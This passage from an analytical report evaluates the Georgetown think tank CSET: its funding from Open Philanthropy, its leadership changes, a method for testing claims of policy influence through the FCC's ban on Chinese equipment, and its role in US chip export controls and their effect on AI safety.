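The remaining risk was that Matheny would leave, in which case Open Philanthropy wrote that it "would need to reconsider" its support for, and agreement with, CSET's future plans. He left a little over two years later. On 8 March 2021 CSET announced on Twitter that he was going to the White House to coordinate technology and national security at the National Security Council and serve as a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, as Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reports. Murdick took over at CSET, and Matheny did not return. He became president of RAND in July 2022, according to citybiz's *Jason Matheny Appointed CEO of RAND Corporation* (2022).

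The promise to reconsider was in some tension with one of the grant's aims, to prepare CSET's staff for important policymaking jobs. Open Philanthropy had picked a founder whom the government respected, and the government then hired him. A funder that chooses leaders for this reason should expect to lose some of them, and should ask at the start who would take over. At CSET, Murdick could take over. He had been at the center since its founding and had also worked at Matheny's old agency.

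Open Philanthropy increased its support once while Matheny led CSET, by $8 million in January 2021. In August, five months after his departure was announced, it recommended another $38.9 million over three years. Its notice of the January grant names Matheny as CSET's leader. The August notice, in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, names no leader and gives no reasons beyond support for CSET's work on security and AI. Open Philanthropy may well have reconsidered in private and decided that CSET no longer depended on its founder. By then it had seen two and a half years of CSET's work, which is better evidence than it had in 2019.

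Open Philanthropy renewed its support early, when the founding grant had almost two and a half years left on its original schedule. It could have waited to see how CSET did under a new director. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new money was validation, because CSET had begun to influence policy. The renewal shows that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but it was judging its own largest bet, and an outsider would learn more from its reasons than from the size of the new grant.

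The $42 million that CSET announced probably includes a separate grant of $3.33 million, also over three years, for a study of biological research that people could misuse. Open Philanthropy made this grant from its biosecurity programme and says it followed the August grant. The two grants total $42.25 million, and CSET's announcement uses the plural "agreements". With the founding grant and the January addition, Open Philanthropy's total comes to $105.25 million.

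### How far CSET depends on one funder

Open Philanthropy is the only donor that CSET lists as having given $10 million or more. Six others, including the Hewlett Foundation, Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation, are listed as having given between $1 million and $10 million. If the list covers every gift since 2019, Open Philanthropy's $105 million is between 61% and 93% of the total. Its share would be 61% if all the other donors gave the most their bands allow (about $66 million together) and 93% if they gave the least (about $8 million together).

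The true figure is probably towards the upper end. Hewlett's $2 million grant in 2019 put it in the band below Open Philanthropy. Hewlett's records show two later grants, $300,000 over two years in December 2023 and $275,000 for one year in October 2024. The three grants total less than $2.6 million, in a band that runs to almost $10 million.

CSET had different donors in 2025. The donor list in its annual report does not include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Only Craig Falls and Google.org gave $1 million or more. The Hewlett Foundation, two other foundations and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The seven smaller donors included Danzig, Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia.

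Donors below the top band can have given at most about $4.4 million in total. CSET's funding from Open Philanthropy had averaged about $15 million a year over the seven years to 2025, so Falls and Google.org would have had to give more than $10 million together to replace it. They may have, since their band has no upper limit. CSET may also still have had money from its earlier grants, and a list of one year's gifts does not show its spending. Its staff had not shrunk much by the time the leadership changed. In CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People’s Voice in the AI Safety Debate*, Toner describes a team of 50, about the same as in 2021.

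Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, when Murdick stepped down, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Murdick stayed at Georgetown and now studies how students can work with AI, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*. Toner used the change of leadership to review the centre's strategy, and that autumn CSET appointed an advisory board of six, including a former under secretary of commerce. By August 2026, CSET's *Helen Toner* no longer listed her title as interim. The centre now invites companies, foundations and individuals to join a membership programme, the CSET Forum.

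A wider group of donors makes CSET less vulnerable to one foundation's change of mind, but it brings commercial conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had strong opinions about AI risk but did not sell chips. Nvidia's sales depend on the export controls that CSET studies, and Google develops advanced AI. Nvidia's gift was under $15,000, too little to matter much to CSET, but Google.org is one of the two largest current donors. CSET requires staff to disclose outside interests to their managers and reviews the disclosures regularly. It also says that its own researchers and the questions of policymakers determine its agenda. These policies address the interests of individual researchers better than the institute's need to keep its largest donors.

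### An earlier think tank that a funder started

Open Philanthropy had studied a similar case, the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank that works on how rich countries' policies affect poor people elsewhere. Soskis's *The Founding of the Center for Global Development* traces it to Ed Scott, a software entrepreneur who became interested in the debts of poor countries. In 2001 Scott met a group of officials and campaigners in Washington. Gene Sperling, President Clinton's former chief economic adviser, told him that whenever a question about development came up in the White House, there was nobody with credible information to ask. Several advisers independently recommended the economist Nancy Birdsall to lead a think tank on the subject. Scott first paid for her and two co-authors to write a book on debt, and in November 2001 he pledged $25 million.

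CGD's founding closely resembles CSET's. In both cases a donor found a gap in the advice officials received, chose a leader with government experience, promised several years of flexible money and left most decisions to that leader. Birdsall told an early colleague that she had $20 million to use as she liked. Soskis's interviewees thought the size of the pledge helped her recruit, because good economists would not leave the World Bank for an institute that might be unable to pay them in two years. The pledge also let CGD refuse work that did not suit it, whereas a comparable British institute depended on one grant after another and had to study what its clients asked for.

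The two donors differed over whether to house a new organisation inside an existing institution. Scott insisted on independence, partly because he wanted a larger role than an existing institution's board would have allowed. CGD spent only its first six months inside an established economics institute, which received $5 million of the pledge for its help. CSET stayed within Georgetown. Neither arrangement guarantees survival. The Brookings Institution opened its own centre on development in 2005 and closed it in 2010.

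Scott's terms also gave CGD a reason to find other donors. He kept the remaining $20 million and paid it out each quarter as CGD needed it, up to $5 million a year. When other money arrived, he and Birdsall agreed to slow the payments, so each outside grant made his pledge last longer. By 2006 other funders had given $24 million, nearly as much as Scott had promised. About $3.5 million of his pledge was still unspent in December 2015. CSET's main funder, by contrast, nearly doubled its commitment in the third year. That gave the staff security and time to do research but delayed the search for other large donors.

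Birdsall had served on the board of the Overseas Development Council, an older think tank on the same subject. It lost the support of its main funder, the Ford Foundation, in the late 1990s, failed to replace the money and closed at the end of 2000. She concluded that donors do not want to be "the last one in", so an institute can raise money most easily while it still appears to have plenty.

It is unclear how much weight a funder should put on CGD's example. Open Philanthropy estimated, as a rough lower bound, that CGD had produced ten times as much value for the world's poor as it had spent, but admitted that it was difficult to trace CGD's work to clear benefits for people. Soskis relied heavily on the founders and staff, and did not set out to measure the centre's impact. He also found that CGD had benefited from a lot of luck. The attacks of September 2001 made American politicians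 far more interested in poor countries just as CGD was starting, and the Gates Foundation was new and looking for partners. CSET had comparable luck with the rise of interest in AI, but attention to AI might itself be dangerous, a worry Scott did not have about his subject.

A successful think tank can also start with a smaller pledge. Open Philanthropy compared CGD with the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, another Washington institute it had studied. That centre's founding funder committed $175,000 for its first year, 1981, and $150,000 for its second, and asked it to find other supporters so that the funder could give less afterwards. Both funders chose a strong leader and left that leader free to build the institution, but the Center on Budget's funder committed far less money before seeing any results. Open Philanthropy could have started CSET in a similar way, paying for a smaller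 team for two years and promising more if the work was good. But it might then have failed to attract Matheny or the specialists he hired, who had good jobs to leave.

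## Tracing what CSET changed

CSET soon had the staff, money and access to officials that Open Philanthropy had wanted for it. It is harder to tell whether its work changed officials' decisions, because they also hear from lobbyists, rival institutes and their own staff. But a funder can test particular claims of influence. For example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, cited a CSET report in November 2022 when it restricted new Chinese equipment.

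### A procedure for testing influence

A claim of influence can be tested in five steps:

1. Establish the output. Find the report, briefing or testimony, its date, and exactly what it recommended.
2. Look for evidence that a decision-maker used it, such as a citation, a changed draft, or the recollection of an official with no reason to flatter the author.
3. Ask who else was recommending the same thing, and whether they did so earlier or had more power.
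4. Estimate what would have happened otherwise. Officials might have made the same decision, a later or weaker one, or none.
5. Only then ask whether the change was good.

The order of the questions matters because evaluators who first ask whether a policy was good will be tempted to credit their favourite think tank with policies they like.

Two methods from the evaluation literature help with the middle steps. In contribution analysis, the evaluator writes down the chain of events by which the work was supposed to produce the result, looks for evidence of each link, and then tries to explain the result by other causes. This seldom shows what percentage of the credit the work deserves, but it can show which links the evidence doesn't support.

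Process tracing is a way to grade each piece of evidence in a single case. Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a test that a claim must pass but that proves little when it does. Timing is an example, because a report can't have caused a decision that officials made before they could have known its contents. A "smoking gun" is evidence that is close to conclusive, such as a draft rule that an official rewrote the day after reading the report, with a note explaining why.

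Most evidence falls between these extremes, and its weight depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance that a report affected a rule, then finds that the regulator cited it. If regulators cite 80% of the reports that influence them and 40% of the submitted reports that don't, the chance rises only to 18%, which is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.36). If they cited just 2% of the reports that had no influence, it would rise to 82%. These figures are invented, but American regulators do cite a lot of material that did not change their minds, because they generally have to respond to significant public comments.

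### The report that the FCC cited

*Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022) studied purchases from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. A 2018 law had stopped federal agencies from buying their telecommunications and surveillance equipment, but only five states had their own restrictions. Commercial procurement records showed that at least 1,681 state and local bodies had bought such equipment or services between 2015 and 2021. According to Route Fifty's *Public Entities in Nearly Every State Use Federally-Banned Foreign Tech, Report Says* (2022), Corrigan thought the true number was probably higher because the records did not follow a common format. *Banned in D.C.* recommended, among other things, that the FCC stop authorising new equipment from companies on its list of security risks. Almost no electronic device can legally go on sale in the United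 States without this authorisation.

The FCC did cite the report. Paragraph 179 of *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2022), the order that announced the ban, gives the finding that nearly 1,700 state and local governments had bought the equipment, and a footnote cites the relevant pages of the report. CSET had submitted the report to the FCC as a comment, so the citation does not show that the FCC sought it out.

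The dates give less support for CSET's influence. The FCC chair circulated a draft order on 5 October 2022, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Equipment Security Order Seen Facing Likely Legal Challenges* (2022). CSET published its report three weeks later, the same day as Axios' *Governments bought Chinese telecom gear despite warnings* (2022). The idea of a ban was at least three years old by then.

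| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Congress restricts federal purchases from the five companies |
| 2019 | FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks asks the agency to consider using its power over authorisations |
| March 2021 | The FCC lists the five companies' equipment as a security risk, and commissioner Brendan Carr calls for an end to new authorisations |
| June 2021 | The FCC proposes the ban |
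| November 2021 | Congress orders the FCC to adopt it within a year |
| 5 October 2022 | The chair circulates the draft order |
| 26 October 2022 | CSET publishes its report |
| 11 November 2022 | The FCC adopts the order |

The ban would have happened without CSET. The FCC wrote that Congress had mandated it and left the agency no discretion. Corrigan and colleagues noted beside their recommendation that a 2021 law already required the commissioners to vote on the matter.

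The report could still have affected a detail of the FCC's rules. The FCC banned new authorisations for all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For the other three companies, the law covered only equipment meant for public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure and other security purposes. The FCC had to work out how to prevent a camera approved for shops from ending up in a police station. It decided not to authorise any telecommunications or video surveillance equipment from each of the three until the full Commission had approved that company's plan for controlling its dealers. It based this requirement on "this record", the evidence submitted to it, which included CSET's report.

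CSET's count was relevant because Dahua had told the FCC that state and local governments accounted for a trivial share of its products' use, and Hikvision had made a similar claim about its sales. It showed that many governments had bought the equipment, although purchases by 1,681 buyers over seven years could still be a small share of a company's business.

But the FCC had plenty of other evidence. Dahua had admitted it had "no control" over its dealers' choice of customers, and Hikvision had no systematic way of knowing who used its cameras. Motorola, which competes with Hytera, had submitted evidence that Hytera's dealers sold to police and fire services, and in May 2022 it had asked the FCC to make applicants certify that their equipment would not go to such customers. The FCC said it was worried about the companies' lack of oversight, and their own admissions support that worry more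 directly than CSET's count does.

The draft of 5 October could settle much of the question. If it already contained the requirement for a plan, the published report did not cause it. If the FCC added the requirement after receiving the report, the case for CSET's influence would be much stronger, especially if staff remembered the report as the reason. Carr, Starks and Simington thanked colleagues in their separate statements on the order, and Carr also thanked members of Congress, but none of them mentioned CSET. That is weak evidence against CSET's influence, since a report can supply a useful fact without being mentioned. Most likely, CSET helped the FCC justify a requirement it would have imposed anyway. An evaluator who thought the report had raised the chance of that requirement by five percentage points would credit CSET with 5% of the requirement's value and none of the ban's.

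The ban closed a real gap in earlier rules, which had left the equipment available to state and local governments, companies and individuals, sometimes under another firm's brand, as Corrigan explains in the Benton Institute's *How the FCC’s Chinese Telecoms Ban Will Impact State, Local Government*. But Corrigan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew whether the flaws found in such equipment were deliberate backdoors or ordinary bugs, and that hackers often have easier ways in. Similar cameras from Canadian, Japanese and South Korean firms also cost more than twice as much as a basic Hikvision camera, which sold for about $90. The FCC did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, because Congress had already decided.

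The order covered cameras, radios and network equipment, so even a large security benefit would have mattered little to a funder concerned with transformative AI. The case is useful because the documents are public and it shows how misleading a true statement can be. In its letter to supporters about 2022, CSET wrote that the FCC "cited this report when banning new sales of these systems." The FCC had stopped authorising new equipment, but models it had already approved could stay on sale. The FCC did not adopt a procedure for halting further imports and marketing of those models until October 2025 (FCC 2025). More importantly, a donor who read the letter could easily conclude that the report had helped bring about the ban.

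### Activity and influence

CSET publishes many figures about its work, most of which measure activity. Its 2023 annual report, CSET (2023), gives four headline numbers and breaks them down.

| Headline figure for 2023 | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 63 full-time staff | Interns, visiting fellows and part-time employees are extra |
| 41 new colleagues | 10 full-time staff, 23 student assistants, and 8 affiliates, interns and part-time helpers |
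| More than 600 engagements with decision-makers | Over 300 briefings, over 300 media interviews or quotations, and 8 testimonies |
| More than 100 data-rich analyses | Over 50 reports, over 50 blog posts and commentaries, over 25 translations, and 4 interactive data tools |

CSET deserves credit for providing the breakdown, but it makes the headline figures less impressive. The number of engagements with decision-makers is about half the advertised figure once conversations with journalists are excluded. Fewer than a quarter of the new colleagues were full-time staff.

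In its first five years CSET produced more than 250 reports and more than 100 data visualisations. It also translated 510 foreign documents, mostly from Chinese, and made 192 of them public. In 2024, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it published over 80 pieces of analysis and dozens of translations, gave hundreds of briefings, and launched two more public data tools, PARAT and AGORA. PARAT tracks companies' work on AI, and AGORA collects AI laws and standards from around the world.

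Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $15 million a year, so at 50 reports a year, each would cost about $300,000 if the money produced nothing else. In *CSET*, an article that names the centre ChinaTalk's think tank of the year, Schneider says a think-tank report usually costs $100,000 to $200,000 and guesses that some of CSET's cost more than $750,000. He thinks the money was well spent because it bought commercial data and surveys that other institutes could not afford. His praise is informed, but he did not set out to measure CSET's results.

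The translations and data tools may be more valuable than you would guess from the little space they get in the annual reports. Schneider calls CSET the closest thing America has to an open-source headquarters for research on China. A translated Chinese plan can help people who disagree about policy, and it stays useful after the debate that prompted it. But this use is hard to trace, because an analyst may read a translation without ever citing it, and CSET has not published most of its translations.

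CSET's claims of influence vary in strength:

- **Prize competitions.** CSET reports that the White House's 2023 plan for AI research referred directly to work by one of its analysts, Ali Crawford, on using prizes to promote innovation. Anyone can check a citation like this, though it needs the same scrutiny as the FCC's.
- **Visas for skilled workers.** In January 2022 the Biden administration made it easier for some foreign scientists and engineers to work in the United States. CSET points out that it had recommended such changes in 2019 and 2020. That establishes only that the recommendation came first, and universities and technology companies had wanted easier visas long before CSET existed.
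- **Subsidies for chipmaking.** CSET says that its research and its contacts with officials helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. By its own account, it built those contacts as supply-chain disruptions put chips on the front pages, and the disruptions gave Congress a strong reason to act by themselves.
- **American investment in Chinese AI.** CSET says that a 2023 executive order reflected some of the policies it had recommended in February of that year. It published those recommendations at the height of the debate, when officials were already considering restrictions.

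Words such as "informed", "reflected" and "laid the groundwork" make these claims almost impossible to disprove. CSET still used such words in its report on 2025, where it wrote that a study of Chinese military contracts had informed congressional oversight of chip exports. The claim may well be true, but it does not identify anything members of Congress did differently. CSET's influence on the export controls themselves is better documented and more controversial.

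### Staff who moved into government

Some of CSET's influence may have come through people who left it. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, went to the White House shortly before Matheny did. MeriTalk reports that on 8 January 2021 Joe Biden's transition team named him senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. He later became a deputy assistant to the president and the council's coordinator for technology and national security. By February 2026 he was head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026).

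Chhabra and Matheny had both worked in government before joining CSET, so neither career should be credited to it. Chhabra had served on the council's staff under Barack Obama, according to the transition team's announcement, which The American Presidency Project reproduces. ITIF's *Tarun Chhabra* dates that service to 2015–2017 and adds that he had also been a speechwriter at the Pentagon. CSET opened in 2019, so he had spent at most two years there, and he had also held a post at Brookings. A new Democratic president was likely to want him back.

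CSET may have influenced which job Chhabra got. Under Obama he had worked on strategic planning and human rights, and he returned to a post concerned with technology. His time at an institute devoted to that subject could have made him a stronger candidate for the job or better at it. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that CSET put him in the White House. An evaluator could test it by comparing him with other Obama-era officials who spent the years between the two administrations elsewhere, and by asking the people who hired him.

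CSET probably made more difference to researchers without such careers behind them. CSET reports that four of its researchers began one-year fellowships in 2022 at government agencies such as the departments of State, Defense and Commerce, but does not name them in its letter. If they had little government experience before and stayed in government afterwards, they would be better evidence of CSET's value as a training ground than two people whom any administration might have hired.

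An evaluator should also subtract what the people who left would have achieved by staying, which in the case of a founding director could be a lot.

### What an outside evaluation would need

Nearly all the evidence of CSET's influence comes from CSET itself, its main funder or its admirers, none of whom has much reason to look for failures. The annual reports describe recommendations that officials appear to have adopted and omit those that nobody took up, so readers cannot tell from them how often CSET succeeds.

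An independent evaluator could begin with a random sample of CSET's reports rather than the ones CSET prefers to cite. If 5 of 25 reports had affected a decision, the estimated success rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 41%. A funder would learn far more from that estimate, imprecise as it is, than from another list of successes. The evaluator would also need drafts from before and after officials saw the research, and interviews with officials who rejected CSET's advice as well as those who took it. Some of this evidence is confidential, and the work gets harder every year as memories fade.

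State responses to *Banned in D.C.* would be a better test of CSET's influence than the FCC's response. Corrigan and colleagues found that the laws in Georgia and Texas restricted purchases from particular sellers, so governments could still buy the same equipment through a distributor. They urged states to tie their rules to the federal lists instead, as Florida had done. CSET then briefed dozens of policymakers. If states that received a briefing wrote rules without this loophole more often than similar states that did not, that would be evidence of influence, because no federal law required them to follow the advice.

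When making a grant, a funder could make such tests much easier by asking the grantee to write down, before publishing a major report, which officials it hopes to reach and what they are likely to do without the report. An honest forecast takes little time to write, and nobody can revise it later to fit a success.

### What the funder learned

CSET's research was also useful to Open Philanthropy itself, whether or not any official acted on it. In 2021 Muehlhauser listed the research since 2015 that he had found most informative for his thinking about AI governance. The list had only three entries: work by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy on how fast AI might advance, CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain, and a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a future economy of emulated human minds.

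This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because Muehlhauser is describing a change in his own thinking. He had a reason to think well of an institute his employer had funded, but he did not need to include it in so short a list. His other guesses that year fit what he said he had learned. He expected a few semiconductor firms to be among those making the most important decisions about transformative AI, and he thought the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan might matter because of their place in the supply chain. These guesses add only a little evidence, though, because anyone who followed the industry could have told him about those countries.

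Open Philanthropy did not commission the chip research. Murdick told Schneider that the funder had no editorial control, and that the analyst Saif Khan, a former patent attorney, had found the subject himself. While looking for what could slow China down, Khan noticed that democratic countries made all the advanced chipmaking machinery. CSET gave him several years to study the subject. A funder that paid only for research on its own questions might have missed this one.

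The learning could be worth a lot if it improved later grants. Suppose the chip research cost $3 million and guided $60 million of further spending. It would pay for itself by making that spending 5% more effective, even if no official read it. But Muehlhauser thought that recent research had added only a little strategic clarity, and that there was still too little to show which intermediate goals were reliably good. CSET had found a point where governments could restrict the supply of advanced chips, but it had not established that doing so would make AI safer. Officials were reading the same studies and could impose restrictions before anyone knew whether they would help.

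## Chip export controls: influence whose value is disputed

On 7 October 2022, less than two years after CSET published Khan's main reports on chips, the American government cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. This was the most important policy to which CSET contributed. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it feared that the government would pursue technological superiority and neglect other dangers. People who share that fear still disagree about whether the controls reduced or increased those dangers.

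### What the rules restricted

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sells something abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants most such licences, and its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) summarises the new rules. Companies now needed a licence to sell China high-performance chips or parts for a supercomputer. They also needed one to supply any factory in China that made chips above a set level of sophistication, and the bureau would normally refuse if the factory's owner was Chinese. Americans needed a licence to work on such a factory's chips. The rules also covered some goods made abroad, so foreign manufacturers could not simply take over the trade.

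Chips are a point of leverage because they are much harder to copy than the rest of AI. Anyone can read a paper that describes a new algorithm, but an advanced model also needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) counted more than 1,000 steps in chip production. At the time, only three companies, one each in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, ran state-of-the-art factories. The newest chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and according to War on the Rocks, the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on those machines.

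### How closely the rules matched CSET's advice

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, April 2020) argued that China's subsidies for chip factories could succeed only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the equipment. In a January 2021 brief, Khan proposed that the allies first deny Chinese factories the tools for making advanced chips, so that China would have to keep importing the chips. The allies would then sell China chips for peaceful commercial uses but refuse them to the military and other dangerous users.

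The industry names each generation of chips after a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer chips.

| Question | Khan's brief, January 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Chinese-owned factories | Presume that the answer is no | Presume that the answer is no |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Possible exemption, with conditions | Case-by-case decisions |
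| Threshold for logic chips | Compares 45, 28, 16 and 5 nm, and finds 28 or 16 more sustainable than 45 | 16 or 14 nm and below, for chips with non-planar transistors |
| Memory chips | Little attention | Thresholds for two kinds |
| Finished chips | Sell broadly for civilian use | Restrict the most advanced chips |
| Allies | All producing countries act together | The United States acts first, after consulting allies |

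The upper rows match closely, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because a well-informed official who had never read CSET's work could also have chosen 16 nm. Transistors change their structure at about that size, so factories need different tools for chips of 16 nm and below, which makes it a natural place to draw a line. A 16 nm limit also put much less of the toolmakers' revenue at risk than a 28 nm limit would have. Khan projected that Chinese factories would spend $1.1 billion in 2021 on tools for chips of 16 nm and below, compared with $7.5 billion for 28 nm and below.

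The last two rows matter more for judging the policy. Khan wanted China to remain a customer because a country that can buy good chips has less reason to pay for its own chip industry, and because its suppliers keep some influence over how it uses the chips. The 2022 rules restricted chips as well as the tools.

The controls on lithography, the printing of circuits, fell short of Khan's plan. He had urged the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop selling China immersion machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. China's leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), later produced 7 nm chips using imported machines older than extreme ultraviolet. As late as December 2026, Congress was still considering a bill to ban all exports of ASML's immersion machines to China, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington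 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The record since 2022 is therefore not a clean test of what CSET's researchers proposed.

### CSET's former staff and the rival explanations

The best evidence for CSET's influence is who held the relevant posts. Chhabra was still at the National Security Council a week before the rules came out, according to Brookings' *Global China* (2022). Khan joined the council in April 2021, worked on chips and AI, and later became the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. Ben Buchanan, another former CSET fellow, was also a director for technology at the council before he became the White House's special adviser on AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Matheny had left the White House for RAND before the rules came out.

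CSET did more for Khan's career than for Chhabra's or Matheny's, because he became an authority on the chip supply chain while working there. Without CSET, the council would still have hired somebody to work on chips, but perhaps somebody with a less detailed plan.

There are several other explanations for the controls, and the oldest predates CSET by almost two decades. In the early 2000s the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in chips, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. The Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, the year the United States began to restrict exports to Huawei. The United States added SMIC to its list of restricted companies in December 2020, a month before Khan's brief appeared. By then officials were already using chip restrictions against particular companies, and the 2022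 rules extended them to all of China.

Other advisers also recommended controls. *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* (Abdelhady, 2020) reports that by January 2020, three months before Khan and Flynn's paper, the commission had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, preferably together with the Netherlands and Japan. But Matheny sat on the commission while he ran CSET, so it is not a fully independent source of the idea. A report from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also recommended deeper controls on equipment with allies. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), which criticizes the controls, traces the argument for them to Khan and Flynn's work of 2020.

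More senior people made the decision. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) names Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the policy. In a September 2022 speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Sullivan abandoned the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The council also had export specialists with no link to CSET. One of them, Thomas Krueger, coordinated the agencies' positions on export controls from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*.

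In its letter about 2022, CSET claimed only that it had "actively contributed to export control discussions" and did not take credit for the October rules. That July, it had warned that earlier unilateral American attempts to cut off the satellite trade had harmed American companies. Three months later, former CSET staff in the White House helped to bring in broad controls before the main allies had agreed to match them.

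Some further tightening would very likely have happened without CSET. Its work plausibly affected how broad the controls were, how well officials understood the technology, and how soon they acted, but no published draft or memoir establishes how much. An evaluator might guess that CSET and its former staff raised the chance of having controls this broad before 2023 by 10 to 30 percentage points. That would be remarkable influence for a think tank less than four years old, though most of the credit or blame would still belong to others.

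### Four years of gaps and repairs

The controls have changed nearly every year since. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the first version by making slightly slower chips for Chinese customers. American officials judged that these chips were "nearly comparable" in their ability to train AI models, according to CSIS (2025). The bureau extended the rules to many more chips and tools in October 2023, and issued major updates in December 2024 and January 2025.

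The Trump administration first loosened the system and then tightened it again, according to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration's last rule would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, but in May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China. One condition, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to users in the United States. The number of chips actually sold under licence may be far lower.

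In November 2026 the bureau closed two large gaps. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres outside China that held chips the companies were not allowed to buy. Data centres now need a licence to provide them with significant amounts of computing power. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

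Part of the reason was a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, who favours strict controls, describes how it became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, three weeks after the bureau had barred sales to companies with headquarters in China. Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. It could buy them without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean. Investigators have not yet established how many of the chips reached China or what Nvidia knew.

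On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026) reports that senators raised the possibility of subpoenas for Nvidia's directors, and that the committee authorised one for the commerce secretary if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Huang did not say how many chips had been diverted, which is the figure an evaluator would most like to have. The controls were mostly working if it was a few thousand, but had already failed in part if it was several hundred thousand.

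McGuire expects Congress to pass three bills by the end of the year. One is the ban on immersion machines, and another would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Both parties now support the policy, so it will probably outlast the officials who designed it.

### Whether the controls made AI safer

Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, which is a different aim from keeping America ahead. The US government justified the 2022 rules by citing China's weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Rules adopted for those reasons could also reduce the risk of AI catastrophe, but anyone who claims they do has to show how.

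The usual argument for the controls is that a longer lead gives American laboratories time to test dangerous systems. A laboratory that stops for six months to do this may lose its position if Chinese developers are close behind, but not if they are two years behind. There is good evidence that the controls have slowed China's access to computing power. In 2024 SMIC's best process was still five or six years behind the state of the art and relied heavily on foreign equipment. The Megaspeed affair is further evidence, since Chinese companies would hardly rent chips in Singapore if they could buy equally good ones at home.

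The effect on AI models is less clear. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said America was a couple of years ahead of China. By December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones. That is a short time to solve a hard safety problem, but without the controls the gap might have been even smaller or have closed.

Even a long lead helps only if somebody uses it to work on safety, and this is the weakest part of the argument. An American laboratory's closest competitor is usually another American laboratory, so slowing China does little to relieve the pressure to move fast. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead makes safety work harder to justify, because a government with that aim will not want its companies to use up any of the lead. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said of AI that "losing this race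 is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He was complaining that chips were getting past the controls, which he treated as a way to win the race.

Supporters can also argue that control over chips may make a future agreement possible. Two governments that promised to limit dangerous AI would need a way to check on each other, and large stocks of chips are easier to count than algorithms. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify that AI chips stay where the government has authorised them. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the bill as a measure against smuggling, but the same location checks could help to verify a treaty. This benefit is entirely in the future and depends on China still wanting American chips when negotiations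 begin.

That dependence may not last. *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, a July 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article by Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET and the political scientist Charles Kupchan, argues that the controls force Chinese factories to buy Chinese tools. This gives Chinese toolmakers money for research, while American and allied toolmakers lose revenue that funds theirs. Khan's figures from 2021 suggest how large this change could be. China was already subsidising its chip industry by $15 billion a year, so it had begun to seek independence well before the controls. But only 8% of an early $12.7 billion had gone to makers of equipment and materials, which the controls then protected from foreign competition.

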